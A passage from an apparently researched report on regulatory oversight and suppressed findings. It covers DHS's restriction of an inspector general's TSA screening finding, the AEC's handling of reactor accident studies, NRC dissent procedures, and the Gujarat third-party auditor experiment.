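On 18 September DHS issued a memorandum limiting who could see a key finding, now classified Top Secret. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, which draws on letters given to House committee staff, reports that Noem chose 13 readers: three members of Congress, two of the inspector general's employees, seven people at DHS and one in the president's executive office. Anyone else needed her written permission. The list left out TSA's leaders, who run the checkpoints.

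Cuffari's office issued its final report on 1 November. DHS and TSA then had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to say whether they agreed with the findings and how they would respond. They sent nothing. Cuffari wrote to the department in December, February and March, and asked Noem to lift the restriction so that his auditors could discuss the problem with TSA. According to CBS News, he received no reply. TSA went through three government shutdowns that fiscal year, which may explain some of the delay, but the restriction began before all of them.

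TSA's leaders may not have been completely excluded. Ha Nguyen McNeill, then TSA's acting head, testified to Congress under oath that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. Senator Tammy Duckworth cites this testimony in a letter to McNeill, published in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. McNeill may have seen a version without the Top Secret finding, or she may have received permission to read it later.

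McNeill's testimony suggests TSA was partly to blame. If she agreed with the recommendations in November, TSA could presumably have told the auditors within the 90 days. But Cuffari wrote in February that his office had been "unable to substantively engage TSA" since the September memorandum, so even a TSA leader who had read the report couldn't discuss it with the auditors.

Congress didn't hear much either. *Prepared Opening Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (Grassley, 2026) describes a classified briefing that Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, held in 2025 for members of both parties, with senior DHS officials. He invited Cuffari, who declined because he believed the memorandum barred him from attending. Grassley also asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, to review the matter, but the GAO couldn't obtain the report or reach the TSA staff it needed.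 As late as 27 February 2026, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees DHS, was publicly asking for a briefing from Cuffari (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security*, 2026).

### What Noem told the Senate

Noem told Senator Chuck Grassley at a hearing on 3 March 2026 that DHS had already carried out all of the inspector general's recommendations and that his report contained "flawed data", according to the transcript in *Grassley Questions Noem at DHS Oversight Hearing*, from Grassley's office. The two claims are compatible, since a department can act on a flawed report as a precaution. But auditors send out a draft partly so that the department can correct their data, and DHS had sent no technical comments on this draft.

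Axios' *Republicans grill Noem over her management of DHS* (2026) reports that Noem also denied that her department had kept Cuffari from speaking to committees. She said he could brief members if he followed the rules for classified documents. But by Cuffari's account, those rules included her own requirement of written permission to discuss the restricted finding with anyone beyond the 13. Unless she had lifted that requirement, he could discuss it with only three members of Congress.

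The next day Cuffari wrote to McNeill that he had received no information, "written or oral", showing that DHS or TSA had carried out the recommendations. He asked for the documents and supporting evidence.

DHS might have changed its procedures without telling him, so his memo doesn't prove that the department had done nothing. Noem had also announced $1 billion in checkpoint upgrades after Congress learned of the report. But when Grassley asked whether the money was connected to the findings, she replied that TSA needed it because the checkpoints hadn't had a significant upgrade for over a decade. Auditors who closed a recommendation on that basis would be accepting the department's word without checking it.

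To reassure the public, a DHS spokesperson told CBS News that TSA had run more than 1,000 red-team tests of its own within the past year, but did not say how many of them resulted in misses. That many tests is enough to estimate a miss rate with a chance error of about three percentage points.

### The case for secrecy

An attacker could use this gap more easily than most, because it takes less skill to exploit than a weakness in software. A passenger would only need to wear a pair of shoes and choose a queue with a faulty scanner, and a report that named those scanners would show which queues to choose. DHS also had good reason to expect a leak, because the results of both the 2015 and the 2017 tests had reached ABC News. Limiting the number of people who can read the report is one way to prevent another leak.

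People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Noem's office had raised the classification to keep the findings from becoming public. DHS denied that she had ignored them. The sources may be right about her office's aim, but that aim isn't damning by itself, because publishing the findings would have helped an attacker.

None of this justifies keeping the finding from TSA. Its staff run the scanners, train the officers and already handle the secret results of their own covert tests. Adding a few of them to the list would have created little extra risk, while leaving them off left the gap open to anyone who found it independently. An attacker could do that fairly safely by walking through a checkpoint with something harmless in a shoe. Keeping a finding from the people who must fix the problem is the clearest sign of suppression, and that holds here even if Noem sincerely feared a leak.

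Embarrassment could explain the choice of readers better than security does, because TSA's leaders were most likely to ask for the old rule back. But that is a guess about motive, and Noem may also have distrusted TSA to keep the secret, although she doesn't seem to have given that reason when Cuffari asked her to lift the restriction.

### What the inspector general could and couldn't do

An inspector general works inside a department but reports to Congress as well as to its head. Cuffari used this independence to test a policy that the secretary had personally announced, and he warned her about it within weeks. His memo of 4 March gave Congress a reason to doubt the sworn testimony she had given the day before. Without him, her assurance might have been the only official account of what DHS had done. Republican senators took his complaints seriously too, which made it harder for the department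 to dismiss the complaints as partisan.

Cuffari couldn't order TSA to change anything or get around the limit on readers. His main legal protection applies when the secretary stops an audit or denies him records on national security grounds. She must then give him her reasons in writing, and he must tell the president and Congress whether he agrees. He had never received such a notice from any secretary. He explained the rule in a letter of 2 March to the senior Republican and Democrat on each of three congressional committees, which Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached to a letter of his own. In the shoes case the audit went ahead, but DHS restricted who could read the result. This left the gap unrepaired, as stopping the audit would have, and apparently didn't trigger the duty to explain.

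In the same letter, Cuffari accused DHS of having "systematically obstructed" his office and listed 11 refused requests for access to records or systems. One concerned Secure Flight, TSA's system for checking passengers against watchlists. TSA gave the auditors extracts from its data but wouldn't let them into the database to check that the extracts were accurate. Cuffari also reported that Noem had recently asked for a list of all his pending work, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider whether to end any of it.

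DHS disputed this account. James Percival, its general counsel, wrote that Inspector General Cuffari wanted unlimited, real-time access to every system in the department, and asked him to justify individual requests. Cuffari denied asking for that much. A department can reasonably hesitate before opening live databases to outsiders, so some of the 11 refusals may not have been obstruction. Percival also warned Cuffari that telling Congress about the access problems could be "bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation". Cuffari told Congress anyway. The specific legal duty to report such problems had technically lapsed, but he thought his office was still obliged to report them.

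### After Noem's dismissal

On 5 March 2026, two days after the hearing, President Trump announced that he was replacing Noem. The dispute with Cuffari was one of several controversies involving her, and the accounts don't show that it led to her removal. Markwayne Mullin took over as secretary later that month.

On 3 April, while the recommendations were still open, Duckworth demanded that TSA bring back the shoes-off rule until it had fixed the problem and Cuffari's office had tested the fix. Passengers were still keeping their shoes on in September, and no public document shows whether TSA has since responded to the report.

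The Senate's attention had moved on by June, when David Cummins, Trump's nominee to run TSA, appeared before the Homeland Security Committee and got only a few questions. AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2026), written for airport executives, records one about the body scanners. Rand Paul, the committee's chairman, believed that TSA patted down about half of the travellers who went through them, and asked how many of those searches were due to false alarms. Cummins promised to look into the data. The question concerned false alarms, which passengers complain about, rather than prohibited items that the scanners miss.

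Cummins took office in August and said TSA didn't have to choose between a secure checkpoint, an efficient one and a pleasant one (TSA, 2026). Better scanners may make that true, but the ones the auditors tested had made screening faster and more convenient for passengers and somewhat less secure. Nobody has shown publicly that TSA has fixed this.

TSA still responds to other audits as usual. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* reports that on 6 October Cummins sent a detailed written response to an audit that had found serious failures in background checks on airport workers, and that the inspector general included the response in the published report. TSA's silence over shoes was therefore unusual, even for an agency short of money and staff.

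An audit of TSA's identity checks, which use facial recognition, was disclosed in part, a middle course between publishing a report in full and restricting it to 13 readers. The inspector general's auditors presented fraudulent identification at checkpoints to see whether officers and machines would catch it. Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* reports that an unclassified summary, dated 15 September 2026, lists three findings and six recommendations for this part of the audit. TSA accepted five recommendations and rejected one. The details are classified or otherwise withheld, so the public can't tell how many fake documents got through or what TSA refused to do. But Congress and the press at least know that the tests took place and that TSA disagrees with its auditors on one recommendation.

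The secrecy still leaves the public with a one-sided picture of the technology. In January 2025 DHS announced that its facial recognition was more than 99% accurate, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). That figure can be correct even if the covert tests went badly, because software that matches faces to photographs perfectly will also match an impostor to a forged document bearing the impostor's own picture. TSA has asked for $41 million to finish rolling out the machines in 2029 instead of 2042.

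## Reactor safety research at the US Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, left a much fuller record than is available for DHS's airport shoe tests. Most of DHS's internal papers on those tests are still secret, so outsiders can only guess why Kristi Noem left TSA's leaders off her list of readers. The AEC's successor employed Walker as a historian and gave him complete access to the documents. His book *Containing the Atom* (1992) traces how the AEC withheld a study of reactor accidents in 1965, and how it let research on a serious safety problem fall behind the licensing of reactors.

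### Two duties and a booming market

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for promoting a nuclear power industry and for keeping it safe. The AEC also developed nuclear weapons, and it devoted most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, also wanted nuclear power to expand.

In the mid-1960s utilities began ordering reactors in unexpected numbers, and the new ones were much larger than those already running. Manufacturers complained to the AEC's regulators that new safety requirements were causing delays and extra costs. The regulators still rejected some proposals, for example turning down two Californian sites because of earthquake hazards. But almost everyone the AEC dealt with would have been unhappy with a finding that large reactors were more dangerous than people thought.

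### An accident study with worse results

In 1957 Congress was deciding whether the government should insure reactor owners against a catastrophe, since private insurers would cover only $60 million. The AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory how bad an accident could be. The laboratory's report, WASH-740, gave a guess that the chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover for reactors licensed over the next ten years.

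When the industry wanted the law extended, Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update the study. Brookhaven began work in the summer of 1964. Some officials expected better results this time because engineers had learned a lot about reactors and added safety equipment.

| | 1957 report | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical output of the reactor | 100–200 megawatts | 1,000 megawatts |
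| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | 45,000 in one estimate, later left out |
| Damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |

The results were worse mainly because reactors had grown and so contained more radioactive material that could escape. Brookhaven's scientists also assumed that the core would melt, the safety equipment would fail and the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, would have a large hole in it. AEC officials suggested that recent experiments might rule out such an accident or show that its effects would be smaller, but the scientists didn't think any of them did. In December 1964 they expected the worst consequences to be 40 to 100 times those in the 1957 report, a much bigger increase than the damage estimates in the table show. Walker doesn't explain the discrepancy.

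The AEC hoped to soften these figures by showing that such an accident was very unlikely. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. This is the standard statistical limit if none of those years included a catastrophe. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of 1,500 years without one is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1/500. A far safer type of reactor would have produced the same figure, because the record was too short to establish a lower limit.

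The company thought the true risk was lower but couldn't show this with data. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, points out that 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year if the one-in-500 figure were correct.

### How the AEC kept the update quiet

Officials needed results showing that an accident could be serious enough to justify the insurance law, but they didn't want to frighten the public. They particularly worried that the coal industry would use the results in its campaign against subsidies for nuclear power.

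Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the division that promoted reactors, wanted Brookhaven to study "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst possible one. Clifford Beck, the senior regulator in charge of the update, proposed a short summary without casualty or damage figures, followed months later by a technical report that didn't connect its figures to the insurance question. In January 1965 Beck also showed the drafts, which the public didn't know about, to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association. The committee's chairman recommended giving Congress only a brief statement.

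John Palfrey, one of the AEC's five commissioners, wanted to publish the update. The AEC was considering reactors in cities on the grounds that their safety equipment was reliable, while telling Congress that owners needed insurance in case it failed. Palfrey told his colleagues in March that this amounted to imposing on large populations a risk that the AEC considered too large for the companies. He eventually went along with the decision not to publish.

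On 18 June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, after showing Holifield a draft. He wrote that the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than the 1957 report had estimated, but gave no figures. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, not to mention the study. David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against one of the Californian reactors, asked Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was literally true only because the AEC had never finalized its drafts.

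The AEC had some good reasons to hesitate. The estimates relied on little data and assumed that every safeguard would fail at once, and opponents would probably have quoted the deaths without mentioning how unlikely they were. Walker accepts that the drafts contained no vital new insights for engineers, but he still concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its work as a regulator.

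The update mattered more to Congress, which was deciding who would pay for an accident. Congress extended the law for another ten years and kept total cover at $560 million, without the newer estimate of $17 billion, about 30 times as much. Legislators might have voted the same way with that figure, because they already knew from the 1957 report that an accident could cost far more than the cover.

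In *The Nation* in October 1965, Pesonen accused the AEC of abandoning or suppressing the update, and the AEC repeated Palfrey's answer. The United States did not yet have a Freedom of Information Act. After Congress passed one, critics used it to request the working papers, and the AEC released them in 1973. Grossman (1980), a journalist, was later able to request a single page by its document number.

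### Why emergency cooling became so important

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency core cooling system quickly floods or sprays it with water. Until the mid-1960s the AEC treated the containment building as an independent last defence. It then realised that the melted core of a large reactor might break through the building, which meant that public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling that nobody had tested in a real accident.

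In October 1966 the AEC set up a task force on the problem, led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert. Six of its 12 members came from industry. Ergen warned the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety that this mix might make the report too optimistic, and he and a minority of members considered writing a dissent. The final report, in October 1967, endorsed the existing types of emergency cooling. It also acknowledged, for the first time in an official public document, that the containment building might fail if emergency cooling failed.

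The AEC published Ergen's report, but its press release didn't mention any of the findings. The AEC also withdrew the report's catalogue number, which made copies harder to obtain. An agency that does this can truthfully say it has published a finding, even if few people read it.

The advisory committee complained that the task force had largely ignored its main question, how to design a reactor that could survive a meltdown. The AEC's regulators thought the task force had been too optimistic about emergency cooling but believed existing designs were basically sound. They kept granting construction permits while they waited for better tests.

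### Research that fell behind the reactors

The most important of these tests was LOFT, short for "loss of fluid test". Researchers in Idaho would break a pipe in a small working reactor and see whether emergency cooling protected the fuel. In 1967 they planned to begin the tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC didn't expect them until late 1974.

The contractor had managed the project badly, and the AEC had changed the project's purpose and imposed strict quality standards. Money was also short because the AEC had cut its spending on safety research for ordinary reactors from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971. Its priority was the breeder reactor, a new type that would make more fuel than it used.

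Milton Shaw ran the division responsible for both the breeder reactor and safety research, so the regulators depended on a reactor developer for the evidence they needed. His division ignored the regulators' appeals for a study of designs that could withstand a meltdown, and didn't always tell them what research would cost or when it would finish. The AEC also reportedly barred safety researchers from contacting the regulators directly.

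Shaw wanted to build the breeder quickly, as did his superiors and the Joint Committee. Walker doesn't claim that Shaw cut the research to avoid bad results. The government's budget office asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC answered that most of the licenses were only construction permits and that "many safety issues remain to be resolved". But by then companies were spending heavily on these reactor designs, which made it harder to act on unfavorable safety findings.

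### The Idaho tests and the hearings

While they waited for LOFT, the Idaho researchers ran "semiscale" tests on a small model with an electrically heated core. In tests over the winter of 1970 to 1971, steam pressure held back the emergency water, and most of it flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used to show that emergency cooling would work, though the model was too crude to prove that it would fail in a full-sized reactor. Idaho National Laboratory acknowledges in its own history that the assumed safety margins had to be revised downward.

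The AEC hid these results only briefly. On 29 June 1971 it issued interim requirements for emergency cooling and cited the semiscale tests as part of their basis, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975). Critics thought the requirements were too weak, and in January 1972 the AEC opened a public hearing on them.

*Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants in the hearing as the AEC's regulators, four reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The board that heard the evidence consisted of AEC employees. Researchers from the government's Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the requirements, so the AEC's own experts were publicly contradicting its policy. A 1973 lawsuit, summarised by Environmental Law Reporter (1973), alleged that the AEC had ignored both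 its advisory committee and the heads of its emergency cooling research. The lawsuit gives only one side, but Walker's account supports part of it, reporting that the advisory committee had been asking for more research since the 1960s.

Other experts thought the emergency cooling systems would work. In *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, Leeper (1973) argued that computer simulations, checked against a variety of experiments, provided enough assurance. The AEC issued new requirements in December 1973, after about six months of hearing sessions spread over a year and a half.

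LOFT first ran with nuclear fuel in the late 1970s. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The worst fears about emergency cooling therefore seem to have been too pessimistic, at least for the accidents that LOFT simulated. Nobody could have known this in 1971, and the AEC had delayed the research that later supported its position.

### A separate regulator

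Dixy Lee Ray, who became the AEC's chairman in 1973, took safety research for ordinary reactors away from Shaw's division and pushed for much more funding. In September 1974 a leading safety researcher in Idaho resigned, and his resignation letter became public. The following month Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC despite Ray's changes. The Act moved nuclear energy development to a new research administration, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

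The Act gave the NRC its own research office, so its regulators no longer had to ask a reactor developer for safety tests. It also allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Proposals to move CAISSI out of its parent body rest on similar reasoning about conflicting duties.

But separation couldn't change the fact that the NRC regulated companies that lose money whenever a reactor is shut down. That financial pressure was present in the NRC's most serious failure since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

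### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through reactor lids. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, NRC staff prepared an order requiring the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by 31 December for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep running until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

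In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue for the country's nuclear power industry since Three Mile Island.

The NRC's inspector general investigated after complaints from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and issued his report on 30 December 2002. According to the engineering magazine ENR, his main finding was that staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely out of concern for what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. He also thought the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The engineers who advised against launching *Challenger* had described a similar reversal of the burden of proof.

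The NRC's chairman replied within ten days. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) accepted part of one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He spoke for all five commissioners, according to an NRC (2003) press notice. In CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, he said safety was the NRC's highest priority and officials had made the right decisions with the information they had.

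Meserve has a reasonable point about hindsight. The staff were worried about cracks and didn't know about the hole, and a regulator can fairly consider costs when choosing between two inspection dates a few weeks apart. But the inspection was meant to find problems the staff didn't know about. An inspection in December would have found the hole six weeks earlier, and the plant was relying on that thin lining in the meantime.

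Davis-Besse suggests that separating regulation from promotion reduced secrecy more than it reduced pressure. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but its inspector general concluded that it had still given too much weight to the owner's finances. Unlike the 1965 accident study, this finding reached the public almost immediately, and the NRC posted its rebuttal online, so readers could compare the two.

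### Formal dissent and whether staff trust it

The NRC also has a procedure, called the differing professional opinion, that lets staff put disagreement on record. According to an NRC history of its safety culture, the agency created it in about 1976, apparently because some employees had been raising technical concerns in public.

An NRC review describes the three formal ways staff can now raise concerns. Someone who is helping to write or review a document can file a non-concurrence explaining why they disagree with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains that the agency must then respond in writing. Staff can file a differing professional opinion if they object to a decision they didn't work on, or if they are dissatisfied with the response to their non-concurrence. They can also take concerns to managers under an open-door policy. Sandra Palmen had no comparable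 way to make Dutch officials respond to her memo and keep it on file.

Filing a formal objection at the NRC can be risky. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covers an NRC survey of people who had done so. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities and 25% thought they had missed promotions. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before making its decision.

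These percentages come from a small group, and people whose objections failed may be more likely to see a bad review as punishment. But the NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews. The NRC (2018) removed the figures for dissenters from a later study before releasing it, because so few people had taken part that readers might identify them. This protected the dissenters but made it harder for their colleagues to judge the risk of dissenting.

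A wider staff survey in 2015 had less bleak results. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that 77% of employees thought it was safe to speak up, but only 64% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. One in five had heard of someone getting a negative reaction within the past year. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation and chose the figures it found most worrying, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General also found that employees worried about the consequences of using the formal procedures. A small number of dissents is therefore poor evidence that staff agree with a decision.

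### New pressure since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) says the order enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, so a slow review may cost the agency money. In February 2026 the NRC announced that it would combine licensing and inspection teams. It expects this to improve coordination, but managers judged on licensing speed may have less reason to want difficult inspections.

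The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is scaling back inspections. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reported on an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40% while keeping the inspectors stationed at each plant. The NRC has since revised its inspection programme, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, told senators that it had saved about $9 million and 40 full-time posts in oversight. NRC commissioners also rewrote the agency's mission statement, which now refers to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear energy, according to *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*. This is a step towards the AEC's dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear energy, though it doesn't restore it.

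Slow licensing can keep old power stations running and make new reactors more expensive, and some reviews may have taken longer than safety required. According to Acharya's *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (2026), Nieh argues that rapidly growing demand for electricity requires quicker decisions, and he has used the phrase in the title to defend the NRC's autonomy.

That autonomy now has weaker legal protection. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A year later, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a president can remove the heads of independent agencies without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts considered this necessary to keep officials accountable to the president, and the president to voters (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). In her dissent,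 Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence. A commissioner who wants to close an unsafe plant may now have to consider whether the president will object.

On 18 September 2026 senators wrote to Nieh about the NRC's rewrite of 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They said they supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety. They asked for its justification for each major change and for all the non-concurrences its staff had filed, though these would reveal only the doubts that staff were willing to put in writing. Congress had no such records to ask for in 1965, when Palfrey objected to withholding the accident study.

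## An experiment that made auditors in Gujarat report more honestly

A dissent procedure like the NRC's helps only if somebody has reached an honest finding and is willing to defend it. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had often been inventing their findings, so economists tried to get honest ones by changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which the economists ran with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

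### How factories bought clean reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the factory and the state pollution board. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so auditors risked losing clients if they reported violations and could expect more work if they were known to be lenient.

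Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories in the ordinary system later reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

The rules barred auditors from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the board disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But the board considered the audits too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following up on them, but the court refused.

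### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 in a reformed audit system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

The researchers assigned each plant in the reformed system an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't look for a more lenient one. Whatever the report said, they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, testing for the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the rechecks were unannounced.

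In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they subtracted the recheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the recheck readings, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then combined them:

accuracy score = (average water difference + average air difference) / 2

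An auditor whose readings matched the rechecks scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. As published, the scoring formula lets an overstatement of one pollutant cancel an understatement of another, so a lasting version of the scheme would probably need a stricter formula.

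### What the rechecks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors there. The results were most striking for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, but 59% of the recheck readings were over it. And 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

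The rechecks didn't find the cluster of readings just below the limit that auditors had reported. They would have found it if factories had spent only enough on filters to pass, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most factories already met. The auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention. They even reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing a narrow pass was cheaper than taking a measurement.

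Combining the study's estimates for all pollutants gives roughly these results:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But even in the reformed system, 39% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks.

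Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed rules than under the existing ones. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The study has some weaknesses. The rechecked plants in the ordinary system weren't a random sample, because the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors worked in both systems. About three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the least likely to file. Gujarat's old system was also unusually weak, so the same reform might achieve less where auditors already face effective checks.

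### Cleaner plants, but few more within the limit

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system made the difference larger. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

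The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but many were still over the limit.

The board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore a much more serious threat to the worst polluters than to plants slightly over the limit.

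Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures rely on strong assumptions, including one about how much harm each unit of pollution does.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got the same package. Testing each change separately would have meant dividing the 473 plants into groups too small to give useful estimates.

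Separate tests might not have settled the question anyway, because the changes depend on one another. If auditors get higher pay but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If colleges recheck the work but factories still choose the auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

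The study has some evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy, which began only in the second year. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay scheme started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. There were also tentative signs that auditors in the ordinary system reported more accurately after a recheck at one of their plants. A government that copied only one part of the reform, such as random assignment, would have little basis for expecting an 80% fall in false reports.

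### Why doubling inspections achieved little

The same researchers also tested whether more visits from the board's own inspectors would reduce pollution. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that Indian environmental regulators are understaffed and don't inspect factories often enough. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants and also assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often.

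The extra inspections produced more citations for violations but no more penalties. The board kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, and the random visits found few of those. According to the description published with the study's replication data, the weak results weren't due to a lack of sanctions. In the year before the audit experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

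When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the suspected worst polluters up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. They also found that the board's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

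Better information helped in Gujarat, but mainly when it concerned violations that the board was prepared to punish. This is discouraging for a body such as CAISSI, which can't punish anyone. Doubling the number of tests it runs may change very little if nobody with power over a company acts on the results.

Random inspections still have a use, because they show how common violations are, including at plants that the regulator doesn't suspect.

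### From experiment to regulation

Gujarat's board approved a version of the audit reform in 2012 but introduced it only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the research. 3ie lists random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts, but not the accuracy bonus. In *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, J-PAL, a research network that includes the economists, describes the changes as "part of those tested" in the experiment.

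The statewide system might not match the experiment's results. The researchers had warned that the people doing the rechecks might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

India has since adopted random assignment nationally. The Environment Audit Rules took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. They create a profession of registered auditors whose work supplements official monitoring. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules' success will depend partly on independent auditors and credible enforcement. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

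### Blind tests in a forensic laboratory

The colleges in Gujarat could only compare one measurement with another, and a factory's pollution may change in ten days. A forensic laboratory can go further by giving its analysts made-up evidence and comparing their results with the answers it already knows.

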